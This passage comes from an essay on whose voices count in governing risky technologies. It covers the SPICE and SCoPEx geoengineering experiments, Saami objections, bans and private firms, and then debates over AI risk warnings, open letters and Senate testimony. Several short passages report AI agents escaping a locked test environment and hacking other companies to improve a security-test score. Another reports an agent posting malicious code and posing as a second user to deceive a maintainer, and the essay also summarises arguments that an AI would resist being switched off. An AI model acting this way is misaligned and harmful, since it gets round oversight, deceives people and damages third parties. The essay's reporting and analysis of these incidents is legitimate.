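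| The team had ways to find out what the public and interested groups thought of those uses and effects | More work needed |

An ordinary safety review would have covered only the criteria in the first two rows. The other criteria covered subjects that the scientists of 1975 had mostly left off their agenda, and critics of the technology's purpose could argue about them within the official process. However, the panel could only advise the research councils, which retained the power to decide.

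The project also included a public dialogue, in which researchers led by the psychologist Nick Pidgeon held workshops with 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham. Almost all the participants were willing to let the hose test go ahead as research, but very few were fully comfortable with using the technology to dim sunlight.

Campaigners thought this distinction was naive. In September 2011 the ETC Group, which had also called for a moratorium on nanoparticles, joined dozens of other organisations in writing to the British government and the research councils to demand that they cancel the test. They argued that it would develop hardware for later use, which ETC called a "Trojan hose", and would send other countries the wrong signal. They also cited a 2010 decision under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity that asked governments not to allow geoengineering that might affect biodiversity.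 That decision made an exception for small scientific studies in controlled settings, so it was doubtful whether it applied to a test of a hose full of water.

At about the same time, the research councils postponed the test for six months so that the team could do the work the panel had asked for. In May 2012 Watson announced that the team had called off the test, mainly because Britain had no rules for outdoor geoengineering experiments and because two people connected with the project had applied, before it began, for a patent on a similar way of delivering particles. Some of their colleagues had not known about the application. The laboratory work and modelling continued.

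The campaigners' letter was only one of several causes. The panel had asked for more work before the letter could have influenced it, and the patent did more damage than either the letter or the panel's request. The patent made it harder to present SPICE as research for the public good and made the campaigners' suspicion more plausible, since people rarely patent equipment they expect nobody to use.

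### SCoPEx and its advisory committee

At Harvard, David Keith and Frank Keutsch were planning the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. A balloon would carry instruments to about 20 kilometres and release a small amount of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. The instruments would then measure how the particles behaved.

Harvard set up an advisory committee in 2019. According to DSG's *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report*, its task was to advise the university's vice provost for research and the scientists on whether SCoPEx could proceed, and under what conditions. (DSG, the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, is a non-profit whose founder, Shuchi Talati, sat on the committee.) The committee could examine the experiment's scientific quality, its risks and the need for public engagement,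 but it could not stop a flight by itself.

Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the SCoPEx advisory committee for a time, writes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that its members had no model to copy. They settled on four reviews, covering the project's finances, technical and scientific merit, legality, and engagement with society. But the scientists had been working on SCoPEx for several years by then, so the committee looked like an afterthought. Some critics said Harvard had created it to justify a decision already made.

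One early dispute was over which concerns about solar geoengineering a single experiment should have to address. In July 2020, Legal Planet's *Comments on proposed SCoPEx governance framework* told the committee that the broad concerns were extremely important but "far removed from the experiment's physical impacts", and that changing the experiment's design or oversight could not resolve them. The SCoPEx team similarly argued that no single project should have to settle whether solar geoengineering was ethical or who should decide on its use, because other fields of research did not face that requirement.

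This is a sound argument about what a balloon flight can settle. But critics had nowhere else to raise the broader questions and expect an answer, so they raised them in response to the experiment.

### The Saami Council's letter

The team first hoped to fly in the United States. When those plans failed, it arranged with the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation to launch from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021. The first flight would test only the balloon and its equipment and would release no particles.

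Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people who live in northern Norway, Sweden and Finland and in north-western Russia. The Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in all four countries, wrote to the committee on 24 February 2021 together with Greenpeace Sweden, Friends of the Earth Sweden and the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation. Their letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), rejected the experiment "either in Sweden or elsewhere" and called for a halt to all such research until there was a global consensus in its favour.

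The letter also criticised Harvard's process. As far as the signatories knew, the project had made an agreement with the Space Corporation without applying for permits or talking to the Swedish government, Swedish scientists or the Saami. Harvard had appointed a committee almost entirely from the United States, with nobody from Sweden, no affected groups and no direct critics. The signatories also refused to consider the first flight separately from the later release of particles, because the flight was meant to make that release possible.

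Talati (2024), in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, recalls that the balloon experiment was originally meant to take place in the United States. This is an innocent explanation for the committee's membership, which stayed the same when the experiment moved to Sweden, even though different people then had a claim to be heard.

After receiving the letter, the committee recommended cancelling the Swedish flight, The Verge reported. Harvard had appointed the committee, which had no Saami member, but it still took the Saami's objection seriously. At the end of March the Space Corporation announced that it and Harvard had jointly decided not to fly in 2021.

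### Would consultation have helped?

Oksanen (2023), in *Dimming the midnight sun?*, found that nobody from the project had consulted the Saami about the flight in the weeks before the letter. Researchers' complaint that the Council declined consultation is therefore wrong about that period. The Council heard about the flight that February from the ETC Group and Tom Goldtooth of the Indigenous Environmental Network, a campaign group based in the United States. Supporters of the experiment appear to have made no effort to persuade the Council, so only opponents explained the project to it.

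Earlier talks might not have changed the Saami Council's answer, however, because it objected to the technology itself. In its *Petition to shut down the SCoPEx project*, the Council conceded that the test might have little or no effect on the surrounding environment. It opposed the test because it saw it as a step towards making the technology acceptable, and because it considered solar geoengineering the opposite of the respect for nature that the Saami are taught. Åsa Larsson Blind, the Council's vice president, told an online meeting in June 2021 that the technology was "not a part of our chosen future".

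Organisers of consultations usually assume that a better design or more safeguards could win people's agreement. People who reject a project's purpose have nothing to bargain over, and they may fear that the organisers will present their attendance as consent. Oksanen adds that consultation has often meant telling Indigenous peoples about a decision someone else has already made. Refusing early is often their only chance to stop a project, before its backers have spent too much to be willing to turn back.

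The Council's claim was strongest for the flight over Kiruna. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls for their free, prior and informed consent to projects that affect them, and the Saami could object to the use of their homeland without showing that the balloon was dangerous. The demand for a worldwide halt is harder to accept, because requiring full global consensus before anyone releases a kilogram of chalk would let a single government block the work forever. According to Geoengineering Monitor, the Council later collected signatures from more than 35 Indigenous organisations for a letter to Harvard. This gave it a better claim to speak for people outside the Arctic, though not for everyone.

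Some Indigenous groups elsewhere have approved experiments. Australian researchers tested a cloud-brightening method near the Great Barrier Reef with the consent of the local Manduburra organisation, whose observer took part. Researchers who want consent also have to find out who can give it. In Canada in 2012, a Haida community voted to approve a loan for an ocean fertilisation project meant to bring back its salmon, and its village council approved the research permits. But the other Haida council on the islands had not approved the project, and many Haida rejected it.

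### The end of SCoPEx

The balloon did not fly in 2022 either. According to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, the research team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work, and Keutsch announced on 18 March 2024 that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. Harvard expected to reuse the equipment for research unrelated to geoengineering. Keutsch gave little public explanation. One of the project's leaders said the project had struggled with media attention and with the committee's calls for broad, formal public engagement, according to a *Nature* report cited by The Verge.

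In its final report, published the same day, the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) recommended that Harvard set clear criteria for any future launch, make its decisions openly, and consult the communities near a launch site before any flight of the equipment. The recommendation to consult communities covered flights like the one planned for Kiruna, which would have released nothing. The committee also asked Harvard to set up a new oversight process if the university continued such research.

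Committee members disagree with those who call the whole exercise a failure, but they admit that much of it went wrong. The public engagement never took place. Bedsworth writes that the committee and the scientists could not agree which of them should lead it, and that the team needed its own social scientists to make use of the committee's advice. Talati agrees that Harvard created the committee too late, and says the project did not apply all of the committee's guidance. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, the members' article in *Science*, argues for standard or centralised rules so that each new project would not have to invent its own.

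One of the project's lead investigators said that if the team did this again, "we won't be open in the same way". Bedsworth quotes the remark with alarm, because it suggests that critics who stop a visible experiment may lead researchers to hide the next one.

An experiment in California shows the weakness of that plan. In April 2024 scientists from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, an old aircraft carrier moored in Alameda, to study how to brighten clouds. The city council voted unanimously against the experiment, and Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports that residents worried about their health and a lack of transparency. One speaker accused the organisers of avoiding public scrutiny until the project was running. The organisers of SCoPEx had not really tried to be open with their neighbours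 either. They had a public committee and published documents, but the Saami learned of the flight from campaigners on another continent.

### The campaign for a non-use agreement

Opponents of solar geoengineering also wanted a general rule so that they would not have to fight each experiment separately. In January 2022 a group of academics proposed an international non-use agreement, under which governments would promise not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, use the technology or support it in international bodies. Hundreds of researchers have signed. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign argues that current international institutions could not govern the technology fairly or effectively, so developing it further would create a danger that nobody could control.

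Researchers who oppose such a ban reply that it would also silence people. In 2018 twelve scholars from developing countries, among them Atiq Rahman of Bangladesh and Paulo Artaxo of Brazil, argued in *Nature* that their countries should lead research on solar geoengineering because they had the most to gain or lose from it. Most of the existing studies come from rich countries. If public funding ended, scientists in Dhaka or São Paulo would have to rely on those studies to judge how the technology might affect their own rainfall, and they would have less evidence of their own for opposing it. In 2023 the UN Environment Programme called for more research from all stakeholders because most people from the global South "are not sufficiently engaged in current discussions", in a report quoted by the Centre for Climate Repair (2025). The centre, at Cambridge University, works on such techniques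 itself and has an interest in more research.

The campaigners say their proposal would not prohibit climate research in general. They can also cite the African environment ministers who called in 2023 for a global mechanism to prevent the use of solar geoengineering. These ministers have a better claim to represent their countries than a group of scientists does, though the scientists may know more about what those countries could lose.

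The objection about silencing is much stronger against the ban on funding than against the ban on outdoor tests. A climate modeller in Bangladesh needs a grant and a computer but does not need to run outdoor tests. Funding agencies would also have to decide which modelling counted as "developing" the technology, and a cautious official might refuse to fund any of it.

### Public money and state bans

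Britain has returned to outdoor experiments. In May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research, announced about £57 million for projects on cooling the climate, some of which include small outdoor tests. ARIA requires researchers to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before such a test, and it forbids the release of toxic materials. A committee chaired by the climate scientist Piers Forster advises it. These conditions deal with several faults of SPICE and SCoPEx, since the rules and the committee were in place before the experiments. But Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders depend on what the agency chooses to publish.

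In the United States, Tennessee banned releasing substances into the air to affect the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight in 2024. Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025, and offenders in Florida can face up to five years in prison. Legislators were responding partly to the false belief that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (January'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026) listed further bills among that month's main developments, and by March the newsletter was reporting that American organisations were resisting the bans.

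Voters can remove the legislators who pass these laws, which gives the bans a democratic basis that neither the SPICE panel nor the SCoPEx committee had. But a blanket ban applies equally to releasing a bucket of sea salt and flying a fleet of aircraft, and nobody has to explain what is wrong with a particular experiment. In 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a narrower moratorium, which covered use of the technology but not research, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (2026).

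### Companies that do not need a university

Advisory committees and stage gates bind only the people who depend on the institutions that create them. Private firms can work outside them, just as companies without federal grants could ignore NIH's rules on recombinant DNA.

The American start-up Make Sunsets released sulphur dioxide from balloons and planned to sell "cooling credits" at $10 a gram. Prospect reports that the company broke no law and attracted $750,000 in venture capital. It did not have to consult nearby residents or publish an assessment before the releases, which were far too small to affect the climate.

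Stardust Solutions, a more serious company led by Israeli physicists, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million, and its chief executive said the technology would be ready by the end of the decade, according to Meyer (2025). The company is developing its own reflective particles and equipment to spread and monitor them. Prospect wrote that outdoor experiments might begin as early as April 2026. Politico's *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months* revealed that the firm had hired lobbyists in Washington, and that it and its investors hoped governments would eventually pay for its system.

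That hope leaves critics some influence, because a company whose only likely customers are governments has to worry about what voters think. *The Strange and Totally Real Plan to Blot Out the Sun* (Mathiesen and Hiar 2025) reports that Stardust and its critics agree that regulation needs to catch up. But if critics have to wait until a government considers buying the system, investors will already have paid for its development. Indigenous groups try to avoid that position by refusing early.

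### The Reykjavik summit

Funders decide which research to pay for before experiments take place, and critics have few ways to influence those decisions. In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for the Global Risk and Stabilization Summit. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field deeply divided over money, rules and use but beginning to become more public.

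Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), part of the American non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, hosted the meeting. Shortly beforehand, its leaders set out their strategy in *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026* (Martin, Elliott and van Osdol, 2026). Under this strategy, philanthropists can take the first risks by paying for basic science and demonstration programmes and by "shaping norms". Larger foundations would then follow, and governments would eventually provide the money and authority needed to use the technology. According to an announcement carried by SRM360's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit 2026*, the meeting should help the field grow "by orders of magnitude" in money and people by 2035.

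The organisers tried to include a wider range of people. ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* says Indigenous leaders, youth networks and organisations from the global South would attend, and that their engagement was "critical for legitimacy". ARC offered to pay for their travel and time. But sponsors and partner organisations designed and led the sessions. The published list of sponsors and partners includes research groups, funders and some environmental organisations, but not the Saami Council, the ETC Group or any of the Swedish groups that had opposed SCoPEx.

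Talati and her colleague Whitney Peterson attended the summit and helped run a session on research ethics. In DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, they write that people from the global South and from places vulnerable to climate change made important contributions but were a small share of those present. They also noticed that some participants were pushing for the field to move faster with fewer constraints. A few days earlier, at the much larger Arctic Circle Assembly in the same city, people had asked who should have authority over research in the Arctic and how its communities could influence plans before they were under way. These questions were less prominent at the summit.

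Scientists and funders need to talk to one another, and doing so in private is not improper. Private meetings become a problem when the participants settle priorities that other people will see only as finished plans. Renaissance Philanthropy also supports the Arctic Stabilization Initiative, a new research programme that uses stage gates. SPICE had a stage gate too, but a public funder ran it, and campaigners could write to a minister when they disliked the result. A philanthropy may set equally strict conditions, but outsiders have no recognised right to an explanation if it waives one.

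## Whose warnings about AI risk are taken seriously

Critics of the balloon flights in Norfolk and Kiruna could appeal to whoever had to approve the flights, but AI companies needed no permission to train a new system. A warning could slow these companies only if influential people believed it, and those people often first asked who had given it.

Some people warn that AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Others warn about harm that AI systems already do, for example by misidentifying people with dark skin. People in both groups have had to defend their right to speak.

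### Warnings from people who had built nothing

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people would struggle to control a machine much cleverer than themselves, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made similar arguments since the early 2000s. Neither man had built a leading AI system. Yudkowsky never attended high school or college, and he co-founded his own research organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

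Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's deep learning team, said in 2015 that he worried about evil AI no more than about overpopulation on Mars. His objection was about timing and did not depend on Bostrom's qualifications. Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute in Seattle, objected in *MIT Technology Review* in 2016 that Bostrom's forecasts came partly from people at a philosophy conference and members of a Greek AI association. Etzioni instead polled fellows of the main American AI society. Of the 80 who answered, a quarter thought superintelligence would never arrive and about two-thirds thought it was more than 25 years away. The article was published under a headline stating that the experts did not see a threat.

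Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. They added that Bostrom's sources included some of the most cited researchers in AI. Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook, so Etzioni could not dismiss him as an outsider. Nobody had built a superintelligent machine, just as nobody had built Drexler's assemblers.

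In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book carried praise from people known for work in other fields, such as Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Bernanke won a Nobel Prize for research on banks and financial crises, which doesn't make him a better judge of AI than any other careful reader. Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, reviewed the book for *The Atlantic* under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying".

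Readers can check parts of the book's argument without having trained an AI system, such as whether a machine with a goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Yudkowsky's lack of technical credentials has no bearing on those parts. It is a reason to look for other evidence on the parts that depend on evidence from real systems, such as whether training gives a machine the goals its makers intended.

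### The guest list of 2017

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought outsiders like Bostrom together with practitioners. In January 2017 it held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar, where participants agreed on 23 voluntary principles for AI. The organisers kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported. Laboratory leaders endorsed the principles, as did researchers such as Yann LeCun, who doubts that AI threatens humanity's survival, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

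A 90% rule favours wording that few people object to. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) point out that the principle on personal data covers what users generate but not what companies collect about them. They also criticise the guest list, which included economists, lawyers and philosophers but not Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker or other leading critics of the harm AI already does.

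This criticism is partly unfair to the organisers. Gebru was still a doctoral student in January 2017, and the research institute that Blue and Hogan list as absent did not exist until 2021. But Whittaker had helped run a meeting on AI's social effects with the White House six months earlier, so the organisers could have found people who studied the subject.

Blue and Hogan's argument about money is stronger. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 conference, whereas many of the people behind the 2017 principles had a financial interest in AI, so they had less reason to propose rules that would cost AI companies anything.

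### Gebru's removal from Google

Gebru had the technical credentials that Yudkowsky lacked. She had a doctorate from Stanford, and in 2018 she and Buolamwini published tests of three commercial programs that guessed people's sex from photographs. The programs were wrong up to 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men. By 2020 she and Margaret Mitchell led Google's team on the ethics of AI.

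That year they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. They argued that large language models used a great deal of energy, while the people most exposed to climate change benefited least from them. The models also learned from web text that over-represented privileged people's views, in collections too big to document properly. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability without reference to meaning, which readers then supply.

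Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied that she would arrange a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper. In December 2020 Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant work, such as research on making models more efficient. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, saying she had broken its code of conduct.

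Dean may have been right about the omissions, but researchers usually fix omissions by revising a paper, and this one passed peer review at an academic conference. Gebru was a practitioner and a dissenting insider, so nobody could plausibly say she did not understand the technology, but her expertise gave her no power over an employer that disliked her conclusions.

### Two letters and a resignation

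In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released the model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It has collected more than 30,000 signatures. Russell signed, as did Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, but the heads of the leading laboratories did not.

Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell responded to the letter almost immediately, objecting that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them. Blue and Hogan add that the letter offered society only "a chance to adapt" to AI, with no part in shaping it.

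The charge of exaggeration is now hard to sustain. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to improve their score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident supports the point about responsibility, since OpenAI had built the agents and chosen to run the test.

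Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023. He wanted to speak freely about the risks, and he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Later that month he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, TIME reported.

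Bostrom had set out Hinton's central worry nine years earlier. But critics could not attribute it to ignorance when Hinton raised it, and he had given up a senior job to do so.

Gebru's allies noticed that people received her departure and Hinton's differently. When CNN asked Hinton about her, he said her concerns were less "existentially serious" than his. Whittaker, who had left Google in 2019 after helping to organise staff protests there, complained that Hinton had not supported Gebru when she was taking the risks.

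### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harm?

Blue and Hogan argue that warnings of extinction draw attention away from surveillance, racism, poor working conditions and corporate power. Researchers have already documented these harms and proposed remedies. Blue and Hogan blame longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority, and say that its wealthy supporters have steered policy towards speculative dangers. The people AI already harms have had little say in that policy.

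People who fear a catastrophe reply that it would kill those people too, and that governments can work on both problems. Many expect the danger within years, so their concern does not depend on a special duty to distant generations. They can also point to recent incidents. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that during a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code on a public website, then posed as a second user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it.

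In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. Among 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk increased worry about catastrophe but did not reduce worry about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. However, the experiments did not measure effects on legislators' time or foundations' budgets, which are more limited than public concern.

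The two camps have also begun to sign the same documents. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Pause AI, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and parents' groups. Union leaders have a better claim to speak for affected workers than any computer scientist does, because their members can vote them out.

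### Who signed, and in what capacity

| Statement | What the signers wanted | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI principles, 2017 | Voluntary good conduct | Laboratory leaders, AI researchers and other academics |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training the most powerful systems | Some leading researchers, Musk and thousands of others |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for the risk, with no specific restrictions | Heads of three leading laboratories and hundreds of experts |
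| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A conditional ban on developing superintelligence | Scientists, religious leaders, political figures and celebrities |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Government help in building tools to slow AI development | Employees and heads of AI companies |
| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | Rejection of Anthropic's claim to be a safe company | Academics, campaigners, writers and founders of other technology firms |

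Most heads of leading companies have signed only statements that would not immediately restrict their own firms. They may still have been sincere, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals. But a statement's list of famous practitioners partly reflects how little the organisers asked for.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has more than 71,000 signatures. Its supporters want superintelligence banned until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". Scientists and the public would each have a veto, but the organisers did not say who counts as a scientist or how to measure public agreement. The signatories include Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).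 Prince Harry's signature is not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, but he has as much right as any other citizen to be heard on whether to take the risk.

Pope Leo XIV relies on moral authority. Days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and the new pope thought AI raised similar questions about human dignity, justice and labour. People can discuss those questions without knowing how a language model works. That November, he called on AI developers to cultivate moral discernment. The technology investor Marc Andreessen mocked him online, then deleted the post after a backlash.

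The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" came from inside the industry. A copy of the list shows 1,134 signatures on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Almost a quarter were anonymous. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, but so did a recruiter and an account executive, so working for an AI company is a poor test of contributory expertise. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

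None of the initial signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, listed a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement for the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

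The initial list had about ninety signers, including about a dozen mathematicians and statisticians, seven philosophy professors and several novelists and journalists. A Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, does not qualify anyone to judge how safely a company trains its models, but most of the charges were about promises and lobbying. The law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe could assess those at least as well as an engineer. Some of the signers who built technology had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Musk's company xAI and now runs another AI firm.

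The signatories also came from both sides of the dispute over present harm. Émile Torres, who has written with Gebru against longtermism, signed alongside Soares and Tegmark.

Hinton was pleased that Anthropic was talking about the dangers of its own technology, according to Kennedy (2026) in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. Soares, writing as So8res (2026), was more critical in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. AI companies' leaders say they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares replied that anyone who takes on that job must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make the race seem necessary. Both views can be right, because a company can give an accurate warning and still fail to act on it.

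### The resignation that everyone read

Hinton was more senior than Jacob Coxon, but his departure did not reach far more people, which suggests that seniority does not decide who is heard. Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, drew 6.1 million in 2024, and one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic drew about one million in February 2026.

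Coxon had also been one of more than a thousand signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier. Lichtenberg attributes the later response mainly to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres over the previous months. Support from Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, probably helped too. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The number of views shows how far Coxon's warning spread, but not how many people believed it.

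Two months later Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He had helped to invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He had also led alignment research at OpenAI and now sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Few people had their credentials, but Yudkowsky had been saying much the same for two decades.

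### Should practitioners count for more?

The argument for giving practitioners extra weight has three premises. Practitioners know the systems better than anyone else. They make their living from AI, so they speak against their own interests when they warn against it. Where they agree, outsiders have little basis for overruling them.

The first premise is true of what happens inside the laboratories. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped only because OpenAI announced it. But people can know how to build a system without having studied how it might go wrong. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's argument that machines with very different goals would seek the same resources and protections. Building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. Hinton thought general AI was decades away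 before he changed his mind. Practitioners may also know little about harm to other people. The makers of the programs that Buolamwini and Gebru tested apparently did not know how often the programs failed on darker-skinned women.

The second premise depends on who is speaking. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Amodei's motives are harder to judge, because a warning that AI could overpower humanity may invite regulation but also signals to investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took Hubinger's support for Coxon as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" before the share sale.

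Experiments suggest that audiences pay attention to a speaker's interests. In a study published in 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people arguments attributed to a convicted criminal. He was much more persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less. This helps explain why resignations are effective warnings, since people who resign often act against their own interests. But the study measured only persuasion, and a person who gives up money for a belief can still be mistaken. Outside critics have interests too, since campaign groups need donations and authors want to sell books.

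The third premise fails for now, because practitioners do not agree. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The typical answer was 5%, and some researchers thought there was no risk at all. Someone who wants to defer to experts must first choose which ones, and could easily choose those who already share her opinion.

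Their disagreement is no reason to ignore the warning. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Few passengers would board just because other engineers put the chance at one in a hundred. Practitioners are well placed to estimate such odds, though they have done so inconsistently. But their expertise does not entitle them to decide how much risk everyone else should accept, because the people exposed to it should have a say too.

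It also doesn't make them experts on remedies. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had alarmed millions of people without telling them what to do. Coxon could reasonably answer that a person can warn of a danger without knowing how to stop it. Slowing AI development across several countries would require people who understand treaties, inspections and elections, and few of them work in AI laboratories.

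## Who is heard when governments make AI policy

Governments that want outside advice on AI usually choose the advisers themselves. These advisers can often speak freely about AI, but officials seldom have to act on what they say. When residents oppose a new data centre, officials must decide on the project, but they mostly have to judge it on land, water and electricity rather than on objections to AI.

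### Witnesses before the Senate

In the US Senate, a committee's chair picks most of the witnesses for a hearing, and the senior member of the other party usually picks the rest. Senators decide the subject and ask the questions. They do not have to explain why they ignored a witness's advice.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach recorded each witness's affiliation and sorted short passages of testimony into themes to find ideas that recurred across the hearings. The totals below come from her list of affiliations.

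| Affiliation | Witnesses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Technology industry together with academia or AI ethics research | 3 | Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 | Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member |
| Academia, with no industry tie listed | 4 | Stuart Russell |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 | The head of the publisher Condé Nast |
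| Government | 1 | New Hampshire's secretary of state |

Eleven of the 21 witnesses had a current tie to the technology industry. (Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants came from industry, which does not match her own list.) No trade union testified. Among the affected groups, the media industry had the most witnesses. AI companies had used its journalism to train their models.

Leach argues that senators adopted three ideas from industry: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead to protect American values. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI might one day help cure cancer but current systems could not. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification.

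Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the 2023 pause letter, testified at the second hearing. At that hearing, Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", though as a senator he had some power over whether it did. He also compared AI development to a gold rush.

The evidence of who testified is stronger than the evidence of their influence. Leach quotes typical passages but does not count how often each idea came up, and Blumenthal may have held his views before he heard any testimony. Russell, a leading critic of the industry, gave the largest estimate of the benefits, $14 quadrillion. Twenty-one witnesses before one subcommittee are also too few to show who usually speaks to Congress about AI.

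### Written consultations

Anyone can answer a public consultation, but officials write the questions. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations in three countries. The American one was about open-weight models, which anyone can run because their makers publish the numbers learned in training.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | A national plan for ethical AI | Open-weight models |
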